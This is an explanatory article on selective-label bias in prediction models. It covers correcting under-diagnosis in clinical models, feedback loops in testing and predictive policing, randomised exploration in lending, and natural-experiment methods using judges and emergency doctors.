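When a disease gets steadily worse, its stage at diagnosis can show that the diagnosis came late. Cancer researchers compare how advanced tumours are at diagnosis in different groups. If one group's tumours are usually more advanced, doctors may have been missing its early cases. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this evidence to correct a model's labels.

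They assume that each person is in one of three stages: no disease, early disease or late disease. At each time step, which might be six months, a person either stays in the same stage or gets worse. Nobody observes the stage unless a doctor orders a test, which reveals it without error. This is a hidden Markov model, so the chance of moving to the next stage depends on the current stage and not on how long the person has been in it. A person's features affect the chance of developing the disease. The model does not cover what happens after a diagnosis.

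In the main simulation, the chances of a test at each step were:

| Hidden stage | Well-tested group | Less-tested group |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 2.5% | 1% |
| Early | 10% | 5% |
| Late | 30% | 30% |

Early disease had a 10% chance of becoming late at each step. With these rates and enough follow-up, about 53% of people in the well-tested group who develop the disease would get an early-stage diagnosis, compared with about 34% in the less-tested group. The model uses such patterns and the timing of negative tests to estimate how often doctors test each group and how many cases they haven't yet found.

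Faster disease progression can produce the same pattern. If doctors tested both groups equally but the disease progressed about twice as fast in one, again only 34% of that group's diagnoses would come early. To separate delay from fast progression, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that the disease progresses at the same rate in everyone. They also assume that patients with late disease are equally likely to be tested in every group, because their symptoms are hard to ignore.

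### Diagnosis at another group's testing rate

The corrected model predicts whether a person would be diagnosed by the end of follow-up if doctors tested them as often as they test a reference group at the same stage. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call this a counterfactual. The model keeps real differences in risk between groups but removes those caused by unequal testing. It doesn't predict who is ill, because it still leaves out cases that doctors miss even in the reference group.

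The correction changes as few labels as possible. Everyone in the reference group and everyone with a diagnosis keeps their recorded label. Suppose the less-tested group has 1,000 people, 40 of whom have a diagnosis, and the hidden Markov model estimates that 60 would have one at the reference group's testing rate. The method then changes about 20 of the 960 negatives to positives, selecting them at random but giving more weight to people whose features and test history make a missed case more likely. It then trains an ordinary logistic regression on the completed labels.

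Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times with 50,000 people, a fifth of them in the less-tested group. They scored each model on new people whose outcomes came from equal testing. A model trained on the uncorrected labels had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 in the less-tested group. Leaving group membership out of the model lowered the ratio only to 1.30. The correction brought it to 1.02 according to the abstract, or 1.01 in the detailed results. The AUROC within each group didn't change, so the correction improved the level of predicted risk but not the ranking of people within each group.

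They then broke some of the assumptions:

| What was wrong | Observed-to-expected ratio after correction |
|---|---|
| Tests missed 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.20 |
| The disease progressed 30% faster in the less-tested group | 0.90 |
| Some people already had undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.01 |

Imperfect tests caused the largest errors. The model assumes that anyone who tests negative is healthy, so when a late-stage diagnosis soon follows a false negative, it can fit the case only if the disease appeared and advanced very quickly. It estimated a progression rate of 65% per step, when the true rate was 10%. Faster progression in the less-tested group had the opposite effect on predictions, because the model attributed too many of that group's late diagnoses to poor testing and so overestimated the group's risk.

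### Chronic kidney disease

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the method to 123,460 people in UK Biobank, 3,524 of whom had a new diagnosis of chronic kidney disease within five years. A urine test can reveal the disease before it causes symptoms. The odds of having that test in any six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for otherwise similar people without it, although doctors had a sensible reason to test people with diabetes more often. Women's odds of having the test were about 31% lower than men's.

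The reference was a White man with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who lived outside the most deprived areas. This is a demanding standard, because the fitted coefficients imply that a 57-year-old man of this description would have about a one-in-three chance of a urine test in each six-month period, compared with an average of 2.5% among people with early kidney disease or none.

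For people without diabetes, a model trained on the recorded diagnoses had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.55, and the correction brought it to 1.01. For people with diabetes, the ratio fell from 1.13 to 1.01. The correction also reduced the weight of diabetes as a predictor by over 40%, which suggests that the uncorrected model had partly learned who gets tested. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the uncorrected model worsened its underestimate for women, whose ratio rose from 1.52 to 1.66.

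These figures are much weaker evidence than the simulation results, because the "observed" cases include those that the hidden Markov model itself added. A regression trained on the completed labels will be well calibrated against them. If the hidden Markov model had added twice as many cases as it should, the corrected ratio would still have been close to 1, and the uncorrected model would have looked even worse. There is limited independent support from two of the hidden Markov model's estimates, which roughly agree with earlier studies. It estimated that the disease takes about four years to go from early to late, and that 58% of people who had it received a diagnosis by the end of follow-up.

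The model estimated that non-White patients and those in the most deprived areas had more tests, not fewer. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tested these patients because of other illnesses that the model didn't include. If so, what the model counts as closer monitoring was partly a response to higher risk. The researchers propose leaving ethnicity and deprivation out of the adjustment where this seems likely.

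About four in five of the kidney diagnoses came at the late stage, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that doctors test people with late-stage disease equally often in every group. That assumption held in every simulation, but it is doubtful for people who can't easily see a doctor even when they are very ill. If they remain undiagnosed at the late stage too, the model will tend to treat their missing diagnoses as good health, and the correction will be too small for the people who need it most.

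## Simulations in which the model decides who is labelled next

The corrections so far start from records that doctors, judges or caseworkers produced without the model. Once a clinic or a bank uses a model, the model's scores help determine which labels exist. For example, a clinic tests the people who score above a threshold, and only their results enter the data for the next version. If the model underestimates a group's risk, fewer people in that group are tested, fewer of its cases are recorded, and the next version may underestimate the risk further, creating a feedback loop.

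### A clinic that retrains on its own tests

Groups A and B again have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group are ill. The starting records contain 80 of A's cases and 40 of B's. Each group divides into ten bands of 100 people, with true risks of 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. The model gets the bands' relative risks right, but its overall level for each group comes from the latest records, which count untested people as healthy. Its first predictions are therefore 0.8 times the true risks in A and 0.4 times the true risks in B. The clinic tests everyone with a predicted risk above 6.5% and retrains the model, and the next round has new people with the same true risks.

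In round 1, only B's two riskiest bands pass the threshold, with predicted risks of 7.6% and 6.8%. Testing the people in them finds 36 cases, so the multiplier for B falls to 0.36, and in round 2 only the top band passes. After that, the highest predicted risk in B is 3.6%, so nobody there gets a test.

| Round | Tests in A | Tests in B | Cases found in B | Tests in B with random testing | Cases found in B with random testing |
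|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 36 | 280 | 42 |
| 2 | 600 | 100 | 19 | 730 | 92 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 730 | 92 |

The last two columns describe a clinic that also tests a random tenth of each group and uses only those random tests to set each group's overall level. On average, these tests find 10 ill people per 100 in both groups, so from round 2 the model predicts the true risks. A single sample of 100 could easily contain 6 ill people or 14, so a real clinic would pool several rounds. It would also have to keep the random results separate, because if it added them to the other records and still counted untested people as healthy, B would stay at 280 tests a round.

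The collapse depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 6.1%, the clinic without random testing would have kept testing 200 people in B every round, so a loop can preserve an old disparity without widening it.

### Patrols and the records they produce

Research on these loops grew out of predictive policing. PredPol, a US company, sold software that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes, on the theory that each crime temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied its published algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug users lived, using a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug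 arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent extra police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents.

Unrepresentative records can produce that result without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols lead to extra records, but not how many extra records real patrols produce.

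The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the Oakland study did not use predictions from a working deployment. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys give an independent estimate of it. Lum added that the feedback result would hold even if the estimated locations of drug use were wrong. This is a good defence of the feedback result, but the claim that policing was out of proportion to drug use depends on those estimates.

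Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for one of two areas. Every day, a ball drawn at random determines where a single officer goes and then returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. With n balls for each area and crime rates λ, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

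n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If the two crime rates are equal, the mix settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting balls, so no one can learn from the records that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area, much as savings that grow at 11% eventually dwarf savings that grow at 10%. This can take a very long time. If the areas start with equal and large numbers of balls, the second has twice as many as the first only after the first area's count has grown about a thousandfold. The drift was much faster in a simulation with Oakland's figures, where the crime rates differed more and old balls were removed. Within 1,000 days, the officer was going only to the area with more drug crime, even though that area's proper share was 56.7%.

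Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If the two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, their formula gives the second area 53.6% of visits when it should get 52.4%. The distortion is small, but the calculation assumes that people report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Many missed diagnoses have no equivalent of a resident's report, because patients may not know they are ill.

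The proposed repair discards some of the discovered crimes. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the analyst keeps 10% of the crimes they discover in the first and 90% of those they discover in the second. Each area then contributes records in proportion to its crime rate. This is another form of inverse-probability weighting, and it works only if police sometimes visit both areas. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to simulated PredPol forecasts, the forecasts fluctuated around the right shares. They warn that the repair may fail if discovered or reported crime doesn't track true crime.

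A more realistic simulation gave less uniform results. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. In eight settings, they compared PredPol's method with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes cluster. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the most equal average allocation of patrols to Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its allocation across individual neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for hot-spot policing based on the past month and three for the version based on a longer history.

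The direction of the bias also varied. When PredPol's method used records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. The simulation therefore cannot show the effect of past neglect or over-policing that had already distorted Baltimore's records.

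A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence from real patrols. PredPol's software chose the hot spots on some days and human analysts on others. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or the analysts chose. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial didn't examine how patrols concentrate after long use of the software. Because software and analysts alternated in the same city, a feedback loop in the records could also have affected both.

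### Leaving some decisions to chance

A lender with a fixed cut-off can get stuck in the same way as the clinic. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the first cut-off is too strict, a learning method that changes its rule only after observing a mistake will never correct the cut-off. The mistakes are all among rejected applicants, so the lender never sees them.

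A simulation with loan applicants based on US credit scores illustrates the problem. The lender made a profit if at least 70% of its loans were repaid. When the lender started with a cut-off score of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model it learned led to essentially useless decisions, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Starting more leniently could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

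The proposed alternative is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance so that inverse-probability weighting can work. One version uses chance only for applicants the model would reject, so no one the model favours is refused a loan at random.

Kilbertus and colleagues also tested exploring policies on data about people whom Florida courts had screened with COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher cumulative benefit, and they accepted the two racial groups at more similar rates. Kilbertus and colleagues treated recorded re-arrests as the truth, although they acknowledge that these data probably suffer from selective labels too.

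Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found in simulations that always investigating the most suspicious claims can leave the model wrong about what predicts fraud, however long it learns. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, appeared to lead to the right model. Under this rule, insurers still investigate mostly suspicious claims, but every claim has some chance of being chosen.

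### When people react to the model

A model can also change the people it scores. Applicants may change their behaviour to qualify for a loan, and the loan may raise or lower their credit score. Performative prediction is the study of models that affect the population they predict. A common goal is a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. If people react weakly enough to the model and the lender sees every outcome, repeated retraining leads to a stable model.

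In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on accepted applicants can end as far from the stable model as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example, everyone would repay. A feature equals −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%, and the model can give it any weight from zero to some maximum. If the lender saw every outcome, the best weight would be zero, because a positive weight wrongly predicts that most people will default. But a lender that starts with a positive weight rejects the 90% and sees only the other 10%, who all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum.

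Their method, like the cautious lender of Rambachan and colleagues, guards against the worst case within a range of possible repayment rates. It sets the range for each rejected applicant using similar accepted applicants. Suppose accepted applicants with a score of 6 repay 55% of the time, and a one-point difference in score can change the repayment rate by at most 15 percentage points. Rejected applicants with a score of 5 then repay between 40% and 70% of the time.

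In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the model predicted almost as well as one trained on every outcome. The simulation supplied the correct limit on how fast repayment rates can change, though setting it 50% too high or too low made no visible difference to the predictive loss. With a fixed cut-off, this limit cannot be estimated from accepted applicants alone, so in a further experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. A lender that refuses to explore needs another source for the limit. A stable model may also be far from the best one, since stability means only that retraining would not change it.

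### Why fairness among accepted people can mislead

Equality of opportunity is a fairness standard that requires people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting one in every group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, would repay, and a lender accepts 80 of them in A and 20 in B. The true gap is 60 percentage points. An auditor who sees outcomes only for accepted people finds 80 people who repaid in A and 20 in B, all of whom got a loan, and calculates a gap of zero. The auditor would get zero for any lender, because the calculation leaves out everyone the lender wrongly rejected.

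If the aim is for equal shares of both groups to be able to repay, a lender can appear to meet it by accepting people with similar repayment rates from each group, even while the groups as a whole remain far apart. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues therefore call disparity among accepted people a flawed objective. A model trained to reduce it may learn to hide unfairness.

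One study simulated lending in which a borrower's credit score rose by one point after repayment and fell by one after default. Three existing algorithms that tried to limit disparity among accepted people ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points in equality of opportunity. An algorithm that ignored fairness had a gap of 38 points. The researchers' method, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes and discourages decision rules under which rejected people differ too much from those accepted so far. As a result, the lender kept accepting some doubtful applicants, and the gap was 3 points.

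The lender earned less as a result. Its resources, which started at 1,000, averaged 1,246 over time with SELLF and 1,625 with the algorithm that ignored fairness. A fairness algorithm that could see every outcome averaged only 1,157, so missing labels don't explain the difference. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the target of a 5-point gap, not even the one that saw every outcome. Both simulations use simple invented rules for how people change after a decision, so they can be used to compare algorithms but not to predict what a real lender or school would gain or lose.

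### What a random decision costs, and who pays

In round 1 of the clinic example, the 80 extra random tests in B find about 6 cases, or one per 12 or 13 tests, while the tests the model selected in B find one per 5 or 6. The main benefit of the random tests is better targeting in later rounds, so a clinic that counts only the cases they find will undervalue them.

If the clinic can afford only 800 tests, the number it used in round 1 without random testing, one group benefits at the other's expense. Once the random tests have corrected the model, the clinic could run 400 tests in each group, including the random ones, and find about 60 cases in each. In round 1 it found 84 in A and 36 in B. The total is almost the same, but about 24 more ill people in B are diagnosed and about 24 ill people in A are missed who would have been diagnosed before.

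In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm called Eva to allocate COVID-19 tests at its borders, based on travellers' demographic information and the results of earlier travellers. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reported that travellers with limited data would also get tests, to prevent blind spots. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 households a day. Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infections as the researchers estimated random testing would have.

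Eva is evidence that a system can explore and still find many cases. But the comparison relied on modelled alternatives and counted infections, not how accurately the system estimated risk in each group of travellers, so it doesn't show that exploration repaired the effects of past neglect. A border swab is also an easy case because it only briefly inconveniences the traveller and protects other people.

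Other random decisions have worse consequences. An insurer's random investigation takes up staff time and may annoy an honest customer. A random loan may help someone the lender had wrongly rejected, but a default harms both the borrower and the lender. An invasive medical test can injure a healthy patient, so it is much harder to justify than a blood test for people at low predicted risk.

Detention is the clearest case in which exploration is unacceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip as unethical, although it would produce ideal data. A defendant released this way may harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. Jailing people at random would be worse, and it would produce no labels.

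## Natural experiments with strict and lenient decision-makers

Many courts assign judges to cases almost at random, although no court would decide whom to release that way. Which judge hears a case often depends on who is working that day, and some judges release far more people than others. If two judges hear similar cases, and one releases 90% of defendants and the other 80%, the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for the kind of people the strict judge would have jailed. Researchers call this a natural experiment because nobody planned the near-random assignment as a study. Emergency departments are similar, since patients can't choose which doctors are on shift when they arrive.

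### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses this variation to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 120 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, and 100 miss it.

The analyst uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the 100 riskiest, as if the court had jailed them. If 40 of those 100 missed court, that leaves 80 who missed court among the other 800.

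| | Released | Missed court, per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 120 |
| Lenient judge, minus 100 people chosen at random | 800 | 107 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 100 |
| Lenient judge, minus the algorithm's riskiest 100 | 800 | 80 |

The last three rows have the same release rate, so the comparison is fair. The strict judge chose whom to jail only slightly better than chance, and the algorithm did much better. The analyst did not have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because contraction removes only people whose outcomes are known.

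Contraction can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, because nobody knows how the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have behaved if released. The 80 failures also depend on both the lenient judge, who picked the first 100 people to jail, and the algorithm, which picked the next 100. An algorithm deciding alone might release some of the first 100, with unknown results. The method needs near-random assignment of cases to judges, judges who differ in leniency, and enough cases decided by the most lenient judges to give a stable estimate.

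In medicine, the doctor who tests the most patients corresponds to the lenient judge. If one doctor tests 300 of 1,000 patients and another tests 200, an analyst can remove the 100 patients with the lowest predicted risk from the first doctor's tested group. The analyst can then compare the number of cases left in that group with the number the second doctor found.

### Bail decisions in New York

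In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this reasoning to data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their model to predict that from released defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, but not their race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

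Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it and still been very reluctant to jail anyone. If reluctance were the whole explanation, stricter judges would start by jailing the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges release.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These stricter judges could have drawn all of their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that 12%. The extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Under contraction, which jails additional defendants in order of predicted risk, the same number of detentions would have cut them by 20.1%. The algorithm could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction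 by raising the detention rate 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a more ambitious policy in which the algorithm ranks everyone and releases some people whom judges jailed. It would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% at the same release rate, or the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in missed court dates. These figures are better known than the contraction results but less well supported, because they assume that jailed defendants' outcomes are missing at random. The researchers therefore also tested the harsh assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The policy would then have reduced missed court dates by roughly 14%, about 58% of the original estimate.

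Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, so their outcomes are known. A national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants gave similar results, with an 18.8% reduction in failures (here including re-arrests) at the same release rate. The dataset did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction and had to fill in the missing outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, without giving it data on who missed court. Jailing the people this model rated most likely to be jailed reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the second-most-lenient judges at the same detention rate. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were presumably reacting to something absent from the data, such as a defendant's manner. The result suggests that these reactions may have made their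 decisions worse on average.

### Goals other than court appearance

A judge who ranks defendants differently from the algorithm may be pursuing another goal, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They checked two likely goals, preventing serious crime and racial equity. Ranking people by their risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The jail population would have been 90.1% Black or Hispanic under the algorithm, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic detainees at the judges' level, almost all of the improvement remained.

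Judges may also care about a defendant's job or children, which the New York data didn't record. For indirect evidence about judges' goals, Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received statistical bail guidelines. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges had not been deciding as well as they could. But the judges may have deferred to official advice, so this evidence is weak.

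The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a systematic prediction mistake more narrowly, as a decision that results from misjudging a group of defendants' risk and not from a judge's preferences about whom to release. For instance, a judge may be more lenient towards young people without misjudging their risk. In a separate analysis of the New York decisions, Rambachan found that at least 32% of judges made choices inconsistent with maximising expected utility, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This suggests that different goals can't explain every judge's choices. Rambachan nevertheless stressed that more accurate predictions would not necessarily improve decisions, because what counts as a better decision depends on what the justice system is for.

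### Heart-attack tests in an emergency department

Doctors in an emergency department decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, an invasive procedure that shows the arteries on an X-ray, after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

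They trained a model to predict this result for tested patients from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. To make some use of the much larger untested group, they also predicted which of those patients would have serious heart problems soon afterwards, and gave the model those predictions as inputs.

The evidence of too much testing is straightforward because it concerns only patients with test results. Among patients held out of training, 1% of tests in the lowest-risk tenth were positive, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. The average test cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, below a common limit of $150,000. But 62% of tests exceeded that limit, and tests in the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained.

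Showing that doctors tested too little was harder. They tested only 38.3% of visits in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons for skipping the rest. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 more cases, when the doctors' own tests had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. They then added electrocardiogram traces to the predictions for patients who had them. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors were making good use of information that the model lacked, so the missing-at-random assumption was false. In the bail study, by contrast, unrecorded information seemed to mislead the decision-makers.

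Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to choose which untested patients to study, and judged the doctors by what happened to those patients. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%.

| Untested patients without an apparent reason to avoid treatment | Serious event within 30 days |
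|---|---|
| All | 1.1% |
| Second-highest risk group | 6.8% |
| Highest risk group | 15.6% |

The cut-offs for the risk groups divide tested patients into tenths, so the high-risk groups contain few untested patients. The highest group has only 0.15% of them, and the top four together have 6.9%. The event rate was above 2% in all four groups. The true rates may be higher, because the hospital would not know about non-fatal events treated elsewhere.

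A high event rate shows that the patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them, because some patients are too frail for surgery. Most of the evidence suggests that frailty was not why doctors left these patients untested. The untested patients whom the researchers flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' 57.8 and ten years younger than patients with a known reason to avoid treatment. Many had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap, harmless and standard whenever a doctor suspects a heart problem.

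The shifts provide more direct evidence. Some teams tested more than others, and a patient's arrival time determined which team they met. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at similar hours and on similar days. On average, they found no significant benefit from arriving during a high-testing shift. But among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a 32% reduction.

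A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that it could safely test less, but teams that tested less also tested fewer high-risk patients. Pressure to cut testing would therefore save money on some patients while leaving more heart attacks undetected in others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute both overtesting and undertesting partly to doctors relying on too simple a picture of heart attacks. Patients with chest pain, the classic symptom, were especially likely to have unnecessary tests. Estimates of the size of the undertested group varied widely with the policy simulated, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the size of the group doctors already tested.

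### Several decision-makers as an instrument

Economists would call the judge or the shift an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* sets out three conditions for using judges this way. Judges must differ in whom they release, even among defendants with the same recorded features. Their assignment must be unrelated to defendants' hidden characteristics and true outcomes. And the judge may affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether it is observed.

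Under one further condition, an analyst can calculate the exact risk for each kind of defendant, including those in jail. With T for release, Y for missing court and Z for the judge, the formula is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(T × Y, Z | X) / Cov(T, Z | X).

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula reduces to the difference in their failures divided by the difference in their releases. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The estimated risk is (135 − 60) / (900 − 600) = 75 / 300, or 25%.

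This is the risk for all defendants only if the 300 extra people resemble the whole group. More precisely, the hidden traits that make the two judges disagree must not be related to risk. The paper proves that the formula is correct exactly when this condition holds, but describes the condition as too strong for many real cases. The condition fails if judges jail the most dangerous people first, because the extra people the lenient judge releases are then riskier than those both judges release.

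In this example, the records contradict the estimate. Even if all 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total would be 235 of 1,000, so the true risk must lie between 13.5% and 23.5%. Without the extra condition, an analyst has to report that range. It is much narrower than the 6% to 46% that the strict judge's records would allow, and more judges can narrow it further. If a third judge releases 850 similar defendants and 160 of them miss court, the risk must be at least 16%. The third judge's poor choices are informative because a better judge would have jailed some of those 160 people, and the records would not show that they would have missed court.

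The same kind of variation can help show whether a difference between groups reflects neglect. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used near-random assignment to judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among all White and all Black defendants, not just the released ones. One way to do this is to extend the trend across judges. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 14%, 16% and 18% among those they release, and the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see about 20%. These averages let Arnold and colleagues separate the part of the racial gap in release rates that reflected risk from the part that did not. They found that two-thirds of the gap was due to the disparate impact of release decisions. Their analysis applies to bail the distinction that Chang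 and colleagues drew between disparate censorship and undertesting.

### Randomising the advice

Courts won't assign release at random, but they can randomly choose the cases in which a judge receives advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for a random half of cases. The PSA is a risk score based on age and nine criminal-history factors, and a formula turns it into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from this experiment.

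They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly. But random assignment makes it possible to calculate how the advice changes it, as an invented example shows:

| Per 1,000 defendants | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without a deposit | 700 | 680 |
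| Released, new arrest | 160 | 150 |
| Released, no new arrest | 540 | 530 |

Because chance determined which cases came with advice, both groups should contain the same number, N, of people who would avoid arrest if released. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on N − 540 people with advice and N − 530 without it. The advice therefore prevented 10 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is. It also led to 10 more releases followed by an arrest, so the total number of errors didn't change.

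An algorithm that decides alone is harder to evaluate because no court used one. The result is a range, as in Guerdan and colleagues' comparison of two policies, and its width depends on how often the judge imposed bail when the algorithm would not have. D'Amour explains that using both halves of the experiment gives a narrower range than contraction, which relies on the more lenient half. One half may reveal more of the people who would be arrested, and the other more of those who would not, just as the third judge improved the range above.

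In the real experiment, showing judges the PSA made no significant difference to their error rate. They agreed with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but still went against it in a substantial share of cases. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. The judges' decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower weights, the range of possible results was too wide to tell which was better, and no weight tested favoured the PSA alone. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judges.

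This contradicts the New York study less than it first appears to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same release rate, whereas the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. A more lenient cut-off on the same score might have done better. The New York algorithm was also a more flexible model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases and present the results as an illustration of their method. Their outcome was also a recorded arrest, so if police watch one group more closely, randomising the advice can't correct the labels.

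Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk tools in court in *Man and Machine*. They find that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results, and that giving judges algorithmic advice has at most modest effects. The New York simulation assumes that judges always follow the algorithm, so its gains are weak evidence of what a court would achieve by giving judges a score.

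### Testing the assumptions

Cases must be assigned to decision-makers almost at random. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients' recorded characteristics were largely balanced between shifts. The share of positive tests also did not vary meaningfully with a shift's testing rate, which is some evidence that hidden differences were balanced too. These checks cannot rule out unrecorded differences. In the contraction example, the algorithm's advantage would disappear if the strict judge's defendants were 25% riskier, because 80 failures would become 100.

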